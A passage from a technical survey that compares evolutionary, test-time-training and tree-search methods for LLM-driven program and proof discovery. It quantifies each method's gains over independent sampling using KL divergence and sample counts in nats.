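*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for evolution. It tested an open-source system with and without evolution, using the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The version without evolution repeatedly received the initial prompt and program. On a circle-packing problem with 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result. The full system also found the best solution on every other problem tested, although another version had a higher average on two of them.

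For the 32-circle problem, we can put a lower bound on the full system's divergence from its base sampler. The full system evaluated 2,261 programs across three runs, or about 750 per run (6.6 nats), and two of the runs beat AlphaEvolve. None of the three runs without evolution did. If those runs evaluated 2,250 programs in total, then with 95% confidence the chance that a program from the base sampler beats AlphaEvolve is at most 1 in 750, a rarity of at least 6.6 nats. If the full system's success rate is two thirds, the data-processing inequality gives a divergence of at least 3.8 nats. However, two successes in three runs are also consistent with a success rate as low as 9%, which would reduce the bound to 0.3 nats.

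Assumpção and colleagues also recorded how often an edit improved on its parent. On this problem, their method for refining good programs produced an improvement in 74% of attempts when the parent was in the weakest quarter, but in only 13% when it was in the best quarter. An improvement therefore had a rarity of 0.3 nats for the weakest parents and 2.0 nats for the best.

Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve in a similar way on the 26-circle problem. Always editing the initial program gave the slowest progress. Always editing the best program so far worked well at first but soon stalled. ShinkaEvolve's rule for choosing parents did best. Gideoni and colleagues' results with the minimal prompt fit this pattern, since independent sampling did worst on this problem. The studies disagree much less when compared on the same problem.

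### Hill Sampling

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a much simpler form of evolution. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit becomes the next parent if it scores at least as high. The search keeps no archive and each prompt contains only one parent, so the simple lineage bound for searches that may keep the parent, T ln(b+1), applies directly.

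The comparison used three problems, each with a different open-weight model, and three random seeds per method. All methods on a problem received the same number of completions (model responses).

| Problem | Model | Completions per run | Sample count (nats) | Lineage bound, 512 per round (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 26 circles | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 | 9.5 | 156.0 |
| Sums and differences of sets | OLMo-3.1-32B | 38,400 | 10.6 | 468.0 |
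| Erdős minimum overlap | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 5,120 | 8.5 | 62.4 |

On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. On the set problem, Hill Sampling and independent sampling did not differ significantly. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling had a high average, but none of its seeds matched Hill Sampling with 512 edits per round. Reducing the edits per round from 512 to 64 would raise the lineage bound from 62.4 to 334 nats on this problem, but the 64-edit version did not do better.

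Beck and colleagues then tried to improve Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem with archives of good programs, measures to increase diversity, separate subpopulations and feedback from running the code. None of these gave a significant advantage. They also tried adjusting the model's weights during the search. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best score, which is what matters for discovery.

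In separate runs with more time to execute each program, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve on two of the three problems. For circle packing, it reached a sum of radii of 2.635983085 after 14 rounds of 512 samples, or 8.9 nats, beating the best earlier published method by less than a hundred-millionth. On the Erdős problem, it reached 0.380898 after 70 rounds, or 10.5 nats, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923.

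On the set problem, Hill Sampling stopped at 1.1095, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The initial program searched only integers below 250, whereas the best known constructions are sparse sets that may contain integers in the millions. Beck and colleagues therefore ran another test with a different model, no initial program, and a description of the known solutions in the prompt. This run reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score, but because they changed several things at once, we can't attribute the improvement to the description alone.

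Removing the initial advice and code did not affect Hill Sampling's best circle-packing result but made the method much worse on the Erdős problem, so the value of domain knowledge varies by problem even for a single method.

### Problem choice, budget, model strength and chance

The choice of problem explains part of the disagreement. Feedback usually helped on circle packing, but with the expert prompt, sequential sampling did slightly worse than independent sampling. Feedback can't help when every method reaches the same limit, as happened when no radius could exceed 0.1. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests on ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat an evolutionary system called AIDE on only two, while sequential sampling did so on six. First attempts at these programs almost never ran, so both simple methods needed an added debugging loop. But on ten programming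 contests with 50 programs per method (3.9 nats), both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

Noisy evaluators can hide a difference between methods. In another test, each method designed a *scaffold*, a program that calls a small model several times to solve competition mathematics questions. Independent sampling chose among 50 scaffolds, which allows a divergence of up to 2.9 nats, but much of the selection favored scaffolds that had scored well by luck. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions, compared with about five for a simple majority vote. After more careful evaluation, ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating independent sampling.

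Larger budgets might favour evolution, because a longer lineage can accumulate more improvements. In Beck and colleagues' circle-packing experiment, independent sampling fell short of Hill Sampling even with 12,800 completions. Gideoni and colleagues still expect their conclusion to hold at much larger budgets, citing later research on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

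Stronger models should also narrow the gap, since they produce good programs more often without selection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, independent sampling reached 2.632 on circle packing. Assumpção and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with the weaker Qwen model, and its best result in three runs was 2.616. The prompts and budgets also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would run both methods with both models on the same problems.

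Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Its circle-packing result in their table is 2.63598, but only one of the three runs with the minimal prompt reached that value. Another seed could easily have put sequential sampling ahead. Bias against ShinkaEvolve seems less likely, because Risi works at Sakana AI and Lange helped with the runs. The researchers also tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive with its defaults.

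### Estimating success rates that nobody has observed

Gideoni and colleagues estimated how often a smaller budget would have been enough by reusing their 2,000 independent programs. If c of n programs match a target, the probability that a random group of k contains at least one match is

1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k).

For one match in 2,000 samples and a budget of 600, the formula gives 30%. With no matches, it gives zero for every budget. The rule of three then gives a lower bound on the rarity, but estimating the rarity itself requires extrapolation.

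One approach is to count how many programs pass a series of rising thresholds and extend the curve to the record. We can check this on the toy problem, where the rarity of 100 ones is known to be 69.3 nats. Among 2,000 random strings, about 57 have at least 60 ones and three or four have at least 65, which correspond to rarities of 3.6 and 6.3 nats. A straight line through these points gives 25.8 nats for 100 ones, and a normal distribution gives 52.2. Both curves are plausible within the observed range, but they differ by 26 nats at the target, and both underestimate the true rarity.

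*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and found that this share often rises along a smooth curve as k grows over several orders of magnitude. For a single problem with success probability p per attempt, the probability that it remains unsolved after k attempts is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained that the average over many problems instead follows a power law if enough of them have success probabilities close to zero.

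Suppose that success probabilities p across problems have density b p^(b−1). The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then roughly proportional to k^(−b). For b = 0.3, it is about 22% after 100 attempts and 6% after 10,000. For a single problem still unsolved after 2,000 attempts, the estimated rarity averages 11.1 nats if b is 0.3, but 18.0 nats if b is 0.1. We can estimate b for a benchmark from the problems that models do solve, but open research problems are not a random sample from any benchmark, since people choose to work on problems that earlier attempts failed to solve.

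*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query in a limited set was to produce an unwanted answer, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the maximum among up to a thousand times as many queries. A similar method could extrapolate from the best scores in a sample of programs, but only if the pattern in those scores continued up to the record.

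That pattern may not hold when a rare program uses a different algorithm. Suppose one program in 50,000 uses an algorithm that always sets the record. The rarity of success is then at most 10.8 nats, but 2,000 draws would include no such program 96% of the time, and the scores of ordinary programs might suggest a far higher rarity. Estimates from observed scores can also be too low. Before Gideoni and colleagues changed the uncertainty inequality's formulation, a smooth curve through the observed scores might have given 0.3482 a small positive probability, even if four polynomials could never reach it.

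## TTT-Discover: search that retrains its own sampler

In nearly all the searches so far, the model's weights stayed fixed and only its prompts changed. TTT-Discover changes both. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced it as a form of *test-time training*, which continues to train a model while it works on the problem at hand. The model writes attempts at a single problem, the evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. (Bounds and conversions to nats in this section are original calculations.)

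### Fifty steps of 512 attempts

TTT-Discover uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A run has 50 steps. In each step, the system picks eight starting solutions, the model writes 64 attempts to improve on each, and the system then updates the model's weights once. That makes 512 attempts per step and 25,600 per run. A run costs about $500.

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

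J = ln E[ e^(βR) ],

where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β sets how heavily high rewards count. Suppose one model always scores 1, and another scores 3 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The first has the better average, 1 compared with 0.3. With β = 2, however, J is 2.0 for the first model and 3.7 for the second.

A large fixed β made early training unstable, and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements became small. TTT-Discover instead sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts. It weights each attempt by e^(βR) and chooses β so that the weighted group has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from equal weights. Splitting all the weight equally among the better half of the group would give the same divergence, as would best-of-n selection with n between 4 and 5.

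The system chooses its starting solutions with a rule adapted from game-playing programs. Each earlier solution s receives the score

Q(s) + c P(s) √(1+T) / (1+n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward reached by any attempt starting from s, or the reward of s itself if the search has not expanded it yet. P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the total number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number of expansions of s and its descendants, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search keeps expanding a solution, which shifts the search toward solutions it has expanded less.

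### The comparison with best-of-25,600

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared each result with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the unchanged model. This baseline has a sample count of 10.2 nats, and its KL divergence from the base sampler is at most 9.2 nats. The table shows five of the problems. TriMul is a matrix operation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and the task is to write a *kernel*, a program for a graphics processor, that computes it quickly.

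| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 (microseconds) | lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Scheduling contest | higher | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

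On the Erdős problem, the unchanged model beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, improving on it by about three eighths as much as TTT-Discover did. On the kernel task, the best kernel from independent sampling was slower than the fifth-best human entry and took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's.

None of the 25,600 base attempts matched TTT-Discover on either problem, so by the rule of three the rarity of its results is at least 9.1 nats. The lower bound on the KL divergence is much weaker, at 0.25 nats by the data-processing inequality, because a single successful run shows only that TTT-Discover's success rate is above 5%, with 95% confidence. There is no hidden selection among problems to correct for, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted.

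Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, writes that TTT-Discover was not compared with best-of-n under matched compute. This is misleading. The baseline used the same model, number of attempts and text length limit, but it did not match the extra compute used to update the weights. If training quadrupled the compute per attempt, matching the total would give the baseline 102,400 attempts, which would add only 1.4 nats to the log of its sample count. The extra attempts might matter on the Erdős problem, but they seem unlikely to close the gap on the kernel task.

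The bigger limitation is that the baseline lacks two things at once, since it neither retrains the model nor reuses earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two on the kernel task, with one run per version and the same number of attempts. These are the best times in microseconds, from their own evaluator:

| | No reuse | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
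| Retrained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Retraining alone barely helped. Reuse alone closed 79% of the gap between the baseline and the full system, though its best kernel was still slower than the best human one. Adding retraining to reuse cut the time by a further 42%. Most of that reduction depended on the training objective, because training on the average reward with reuse only brought the time down to 1,986.

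### Measuring how far the weights have moved

With a retrained open model, we can measure a divergence that we could only bound for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Write π₀ for the original model and π for the retrained one. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of π from π₀ is the average, over texts that π writes, of

Σ ln( π(token) / π₀(token) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text and each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before. To estimate it, one samples texts from the retrained model and computes their probabilities under both models. This is easy here because TTT-Discover trains only a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*. Switching off the adapter restores the original model.

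Training subtracts λ times the same log ratio from each attempt's learning signal as a penalty, with λ = 0.1 on most problems and 0.01 on the programming contests. We cannot tell from these settings how far the model moved. If training on one fixed prompt continued until reward and penalty balanced, an attempt whose weight in the objective was higher by 1 than another's would have a log ratio higher by 10 nats with λ = 0.1, or by 100 nats with λ = 0.01. Fifty steps of training may stop well short of this balance, but the penalty leaves room for large changes.

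A divergence measured on the full texts could also greatly overstate the change in the programs themselves. In their cost estimate, Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume about 16,000 generated tokens per attempt, most of them presumably reasoning before the program. An average shift of 0.001 nats per token would add up to 16 nats, more than the bound for best-of-25,600, even if it affected only the wording of the reasoning. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence for the programs alone is at most the divergence for the full texts, and it could be far smaller.

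Selection adds at most ln 25,600, or 10.2 nats, on top of this, relative to the averaged proposal distribution. Here that distribution mixes 50 successive versions of the model and many different prompts.

Adding this selection term to the measured divergence can greatly understate the distance from the original model. The measured divergence averages the log ratio over everything the retrained model writes, but we need the average over the programs that the search selects. Suppose the original model writes a record-setting program once in a million attempts, the retrained model does so once in a hundred, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.08 nats, because 99% of the retrained model's output is ordinary. Adding ln 512 gives an estimate of 6.3 nats. However, the best of 512 attempts sets the record 99.4% of the time, so the distribution of selected programs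 is about 13.7 nats from the original model.

The KL divergence also depends on the prompts used. Comparing the two models on the same prompt isolates the change in weights. To measure the full distance from the base sampler, we must compute the original model's probabilities with the starting prompt and the retrained model's with the prompts it received.

### Repeated runs

In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of TTT-Discover three times per problem, along with the best-of-25,600 baseline and several other methods. Their system, CURIO, adds a reward for unpredictability to keep the training from settling too early on whatever scores well. A small network tries to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token. The model gets a bonus when that prediction is unusually poor, but only at tokens other than its first choice.

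The table gives mean results with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. SimpleTES is a search that refines and reuses earlier solutions without retraining. The last problem is to find a 29×29 matrix of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

| Problem | Better if | Best-of-25,600 | SimpleTES | TTT-Discover | CURIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.381091 | 0.381006 | 0.380995 | 0.380932 |
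| First autocorrelation | lower | 1.51032 | 1.50628 | 1.50546 | 1.50513 |
| Second autocorrelation | higher | 0.9318 | 0.9458 | 0.9463 | 0.9481 |
| Third autocorrelation | lower | 1.5081 | 1.4951 | 1.4935 | 1.4846 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63570 | 2.63597 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| Largest determinant | higher | 0.5554 | 0.5776 | 0.5809 | 0.6048 |

TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 on all six problems, and did so again with a 14-billion-weight model. But with the smaller model, SimpleTES achieved 83% to 97% of the same improvement while keeping the weights frozen. That fits the kernel experiment, where reuse also accounted for most of the gain. With the larger model, the share varied much more, from 37% to over 100%. These percentages give equal weight to equal increases in score, although the last increases may well be the hardest to achieve.

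Retraining does not always beat independent sampling. ThetaEvolve, a similar system from 2025, also updates its model on a single problem. In Feng and colleagues' tests, ThetaEvolve beat best-of-25,600 on all six problems with the smaller model but lost on four with the larger one. Its best published bound on the first autocorrelation inequality, 1.50314, came from refining AlphaEvolve's construction, so ThetaEvolve's sample count leaves out the selection in AlphaEvolve's run. TTT-Discover reached 1.50287 from random starting points.

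Feng and colleagues report only the means, so we cannot tell how often individual runs succeeded. If all three retrained runs on one problem beat every one of the baseline's 76,800 attempts, the rarity of that result would be at least 10.2 nats, and the KL divergence from the base sampler would be at least 3.1 nats. Feng and colleagues also caution that equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal numbers of tokens or equal training compute.

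### Forward and reverse KL penalties

Retraining can reduce the variety of programs a model writes, which is a problem for a search that depends on new ideas. The size of this reduction may depend on the direction of the KL penalty. TTT-Discover uses reverse KL, D(π‖π₀), which averages over the retrained model's output. Forward KL, D(π₀‖π), averages over the original model's output instead, so it penalizes the retrained model for becoming unlikely to write programs that the original would write.

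For example, suppose the original model writes four kinds of program equally often. If retraining raises one kind to 97% and leaves the other three at 1% each, the reverse KL is 1.2 nats and the forward KL is 2.1. If the other three fall to 0.01% each, the reverse KL rises only to 1.4 nats, close to its maximum of ln 4, while the forward KL rises to 5.5. A penalty on the reverse KL therefore does little to stop the rare kinds from disappearing.

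Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, tested both directions of KL divergence in EvoTune, a system that combines a FunSearch-style search with retraining. After every 3,200 outputs, EvoTune trains on pairs of better and worse programs from the search so far. Each round of training restarts from the original weights, which also helps to preserve variety. On a bin-packing task with a small Llama model, both versions beat the same search without training. The forward-KL version found better programs and more distinct scores than the reverse-KL version. This result comes from only one task and one model, and programs with different scores may still use the same ideas.

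EvoTune also shows that a sample count can reflect little of the effect of retraining. Surina and colleagues compared it with the frozen search on three tasks with three small models, averaging ten runs per combination. In eight of the nine combinations, EvoTune's top 50 programs were better after 16,000 outputs than the frozen search's were after 22,400. Those budgets differ by only 0.3 nats. Training raised the average score in nearly every run, but significant gains among the best programs required careful tuning.

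### When further training hurt

Barnes found that training beyond one or two steps made results worse. The experiments used KernelBench, a set of tasks in writing fast GPU code, and a version of gpt-oss-120b already trained on 80 similar tasks. Each step trained the model on 32 attempts at each of five tasks. An attempt succeeded if its code was correct and faster than the reference. In one run, the success rate peaked at 42.5% after two steps and fell to 36.3% after the third. When the model was trained on each task separately, performance on four of the five still peaked within two steps.

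Barnes's headline comparison, a 90% success rate for best-of-64 against 30.6% for the best retrained version, is less informative. The 90% is the share of tasks on which at least one of 64 attempts succeeded, while the 30.6% appears to be the share of single attempts that succeeded. Without training, 39.8% of single attempts succeeded, so training still lowered the success rate, but only by about nine percentage points.

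Barnes blames *over-sharpening*, in which training concentrates the model on mediocre solutions that happened to succeed early. One measurement offered as evidence seems to contradict this. Barnes computed the string surprisal of 320 fixed attempts during training and found that its correlation with speed went from −0.20 to −0.28. Barnes reads this as growing confidence in the worst kernels, but a negative correlation means that slower kernels have higher surprisal, so the model was becoming less confident in them.

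Barnes suggests that kernel tasks need few updates because their rewards are *dense*, meaning attempts earn graded scores instead of a pass or fail, whereas TTT-Discover's problems have sparse rewards. This can't be the whole explanation, because TTT-Discover requires graded rewards and kept improving over 50 steps on a kernel task of its own.

The training methods differ more than the rewards do. Barnes used a standard method that optimizes the average reward, did not reuse earlier solutions, and drew 320 attempts. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues optimized the average reward without reusing solutions, they also barely improved on independent sampling, at 5,329 microseconds compared with 5,352. Barnes acknowledges these differences and leaves open whether TTT-Discover's methods and larger budget would prevent the decline on KernelBench.

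## Tree search: AlphaGo, AlphaProof and scientific software

TTT-Discover's rule for choosing starting solutions comes from game-playing programs, which use *Monte Carlo tree search* to explore sequences of moves and concentrate on the promising ones. In the best-known programs, a neural network gives every move a probability in advance. We can compare these probabilities with the moves the search goes on to explore, and so measure its effect one decision at a time. (Conversions to nats, worked examples and bounds in this section are original calculations.)

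### How AlphaGo chooses a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, called the *prior*. The researchers trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict expert players' next moves, and it predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions not used in training. A second network, the *value network*, estimates who will win from a given position.

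The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. It repeats four steps, and one pass through them is a *simulation*:

1. **Selection.** Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest selection score, again and again, to the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** If the search has come this way often enough, add the next position to the tree and store the prior of each legal move there.
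3. **Evaluation.** Estimate the position's value by combining the value network's output with the result of one quick, partly random game played to the end.
4. **Backup.** Return along the path, add one to the visit count of each move, and update its average value.

The selection score of move a in position s is

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the move's average value so far, P(s,a) is its prior and N(s,a) is its visit count. The sum runs over all moves b in the position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. As in TTT-Discover's version of the rule, the second term favours options with a high prior and few visits, but the values gradually come to matter more as the search continues. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

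### A position with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 60%, 30% and 10% and values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The best move, C, has the lowest prior. For simplicity, assume these values are available from the start and never change, and set c to 1. Applying the selection rule repeatedly gives these visit counts (the last row is approximate).

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | KL divergence of visits from prior (nats) | ln(simulations) |
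|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 18 | 13 | 69 | 1.01 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 148 | 9,654 | 2.08 | 9.2 |

For 100 simulations, the divergence is

0.18 ln(0.18/0.60) + 0.13 ln(0.13/0.30) + 0.69 ln(0.69/0.10) = 1.01 nats.

The KL divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.10), or 2.3 nats, which it would reach if every visit went to C. The logarithm of the number of simulations has no such limit. Most of the 10,000 simulations return to a move the search has already tried, so they are not 10,000 independent candidates for the decision.

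The move AlphaGo would play can diverge further from the prior than the visit counts do. After 100 simulations it would play C every time, a divergence of 2.3 nats. After ten it would play A, a divergence of ln(1/0.60), or 0.5 nats. But a program with no search that always played the move with the highest prior would also diverge by 0.5 nats. Some of the divergence of the played moves therefore comes from always picking the top-ranked move, so the visit counts are a better guide to what the search contributed.

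For a sequence of decisions, we can compute this divergence at each node and add the results along the path the search chose. If the program picked each move with probability equal to its share of the visits, then by the chain rule the average of this sum over all paths would equal the KL divergence between whole sequences. In a game, the sum should include only the program's own moves, since the opponent chooses the others.

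Nodes deep in the tree have few visits, which can inflate the measured KL divergence. A node with a single visit has 100% of its visits on one move. If that move's prior is 60%, the node adds 0.5 nats even though the search has not compared any moves there. Running a fresh search at each position on the path avoids this problem.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game surprised experts. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives this move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which is a surprisal of 9.2 nats for a single decision.

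The figure is best read as an estimate of how often a human expert would play the move, though the page does not specify whose probability it is. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, which beat the European champion Fan Hui five months before the Lee match, the prior came from the network trained on human games. The version that played Lee used a similar approach.

A prior this low is common among legal moves. A typical Go position has about 250 of them, and if the network gave ten moves 99% of the probability, the other 240 would average about 1 in 24,000 each. Nearly all of these low-prior moves are bad, so Move 37 was unusual because it was good.

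A move that human players would rarely choose can be the search's usual choice. katbailey's blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low prior. If so, AlphaGo might have chosen it nearly every time from the same position, with some variation because the quick games in the evaluation step are random. We can't tell from one game how often AlphaGo would repeat the move, but the data-processing inequality gives a lower bound on the divergence for this decision at any assumed frequency. The bound is 8.0 nats if AlphaGo would play the move in 90% of repeated searches, and 0.6 nats if it would do so in 10%.

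The prior that the search used may also have differed from the reported figure. With c = 1 and a prior of 1 in 10,000, the exploration term of an unvisited move reaches 0.1 only after a million simulations. But AlphaGo adjusts the network's probabilities with a temperature setting before storing them. If this raised each probability to the power 2/3, for example, 1 in 10,000 would become about 1 in 460, and the term would reach 0.1 after about 2,200 simulations. (This ignores the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one again.)

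The 9.2 nats also depend on which network is used. Silver and colleagues had a stronger policy network, trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, which won over 80% of its games against the one trained on human moves. But the human-trained network worked better as a prior, presumably because people consider a more diverse set of promising moves. The stronger network may have given move 37 a much higher probability.

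Google DeepMind gives the same probability, 1 in 10,000, for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which helped him win. Lee found that move without AlphaGo's tree search, so a surprisal of 9.2 nats under this prior does not by itself indicate machine search.

### Visit counts as the solution of an optimization problem

The selection formula began as a hand-made rule. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visits it produces approximately solve a problem from reinforcement learning. The problem is to choose a distribution y over the moves in a position that maximizes

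Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ D(P‖y).

The first term is the average value of the moves under y, and the second is a penalty for departing from the prior P. For a position with N visits and k legal moves, λ = c√N / (k + N). The penalty weakens roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search depends more on the values and less on the prior.

The solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three moves above and 100 simulations, it gives 18.5%, 13.6% and 67.9%, close to the actual visit counts of 18, 13 and 69.

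The penalty averages over the prior, so it is the forward KL of the previous section. Grill and colleagues call it "reversed" because methods for training policies more often use D(y‖P). The forward penalty is infinite if y gives zero probability to a move with a positive prior, so the search never abandons any move completely. In the example, move A still receives 2% of the visits after 10,000 simulations. With a penalty on D(y‖P) and the same λ, the solution would be proportional to P(a) e^(Q(a)/λ), and A's share would be less than one in a trillion.

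The table above gives the divergence from visits to prior, but the penalty in the formula uses the opposite direction, so a large λ does not set a simple ceiling on the nats we measure.

Grill and colleagues also tested a version of MuZero, one of AlphaGo's successors, that used the exact solution in place of visit counts. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, this version did much better than standard MuZero with 5 simulations per step but only slightly better with 50. Five visits are too few to represent a distribution over 18 actions. The exact solution might therefore give better estimates of divergence than visit counts at rarely visited nodes.

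### Proof search and AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, uses tree search to find mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. A node in the tree is a *proof state*, which lists the statements still to prove and the facts available for proving them. A move is a *tactic*, a command that changes the proof state, for example by simplifying an equation or splitting a statement into cases. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), the AI in such systems predicts which paths are likely to succeed, and Lean's core program checks every step.

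Proofs differ from games in two ways that matter for counting nats. A tactic is a piece of text, so the search cannot list every possible move and can only choose among those its network generates. A proof can also branch. For example, a tactic might split the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n into one case for even n and another for odd n. Both cases must be proved, so the path sum includes every decision in both. If choosing the split contributes 1 nat, the even case 3 and the odd case 4, the total is 8 nats.

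In proof search, counting simulations overstates the number of independent attempts even more than in Go. Suppose a proof has 30 tactics and a search runs 300,000 simulations, each of which tries one new tactic. An independent attempt at the whole proof would use 30 tactics, so the same number of tactics would make only 10,000 attempts. This lowers the sample count from 12.6 to 9.2 nats. Even 10,000 is too high, because many simulations share their early tactics. If 90% of them begin with the same tactic and it can't lead to a proof, all of those simulations fail.

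However, neither count limits how far the search can move from its base sampler. Suppose that only one tactic works at each of the 30 steps, and that the network samples it 10% of the time. A complete independent attempt then succeeds with probability 10^(−30), a rarity of 69.1 nats. If a perfect value estimate identified each correct tactic immediately, the search would need about 10 tries per step, or 300 in total (5.7 nats). Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards a proof, so the gain depends on how good the value estimates are.

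AlphaProof also used test-time training at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, continuing to learn from variations of the contest problems while it worked on them. This training changes the prior. Suppose the original network gives a crucial tactic a probability of 1 in 1,000, training on variations raises this to 1 in 10, and the search then gives the tactic 90% of its visits. The log ratio for this tactic is 2.2 nats relative to the retrained network and 6.8 nats relative to the original, with training contributing 4.6 of the 6.8. Counting only simulations on the contest problem would also leave out the attempts at the variations.

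### Google's search for scientific software

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a tree search without a policy prior. The system, ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), writes scientific programs that a computer can score, such as programs that forecast hospital admissions. Each node in the tree is a complete program. ERA selects a node, gives its code and score to a language model, and adds the model's new version to the tree as a child of that node.

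ERA's selection formula resembles AlphaGo's, with two changes. It replaces each program's value with its rank among all programs so far, and it gives every program the same prior, one divided by the number of programs in the tree. ERA can also return to any earlier program without working down from the top of the tree.

With a flat prior, the KL divergence between visits and prior would measure only how unevenly ERA returns to its programs, not how far those programs are from what the language model writes on its own. We therefore have to go back to sample counts and comparisons with independent sampling.

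| Task | Nodes per run | Sample count (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a single time series dataset | 300 | 5.7 |
| Combining single-cell data from different batches | 500 | 6.2 |
| Computing difficult integrals | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions | 2,000 | 7.6 |

Scores stop improving after 300 to 1,000 nodes, so the last 0.7 nats of a 2,000-node run may add very little.

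### 128 nodes against 1,000 independent calls

Aygün and colleagues used five language models to compare ERA searches of 128 nodes with the best of 1,000 independent calls on two tasks. One was to combine measurements of single cells from different batches, removing technical differences while keeping biological ones. The other was to forecast flu. The table gives the best result from three experiments with each method.

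| Model | Cell data, best-of-1,000 (higher is better) | Cell data, ERA | Flu, best-of-1,000 (lower is better) | Flu, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

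ERA did better than independent sampling in nine of the ten comparisons while generating about an eighth as many programs (a sample count of 4.9 nats per run, compared with 6.9). Results typically vary between experiments by about 0.01 on the cell data and about one point on the flu task, so both differences for Claude and the cell-data difference for GPT-5 could be due to chance. ERA did better in the other seven comparisons.

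Each figure is the best of three experiments, so the full comparison is between 384 programs (5.95 nats) and 3,000 programs (8.01 nats). The gap is still 2.1 nats. As in other searches with feedback, ERA's distance from the base sampler can exceed 4.9 nats. Each ERA prompt contains one parent, so the archive version of the lineage bound applies. That bound is 33.1 nats for a ten-step lineage among 128 programs.

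In the flu result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of 3,000 independent programs scored better than 92.39, so by the rule of three, the rarity of ERA's 72.70 is at least 6.9 nats. The gap between the two scores is about twenty times the typical variation, so all three ERA runs probably beat 92.39. If they did, ERA's KL divergence from the base sampler is at least 1.9 nats, using 95% limits for both success rates.

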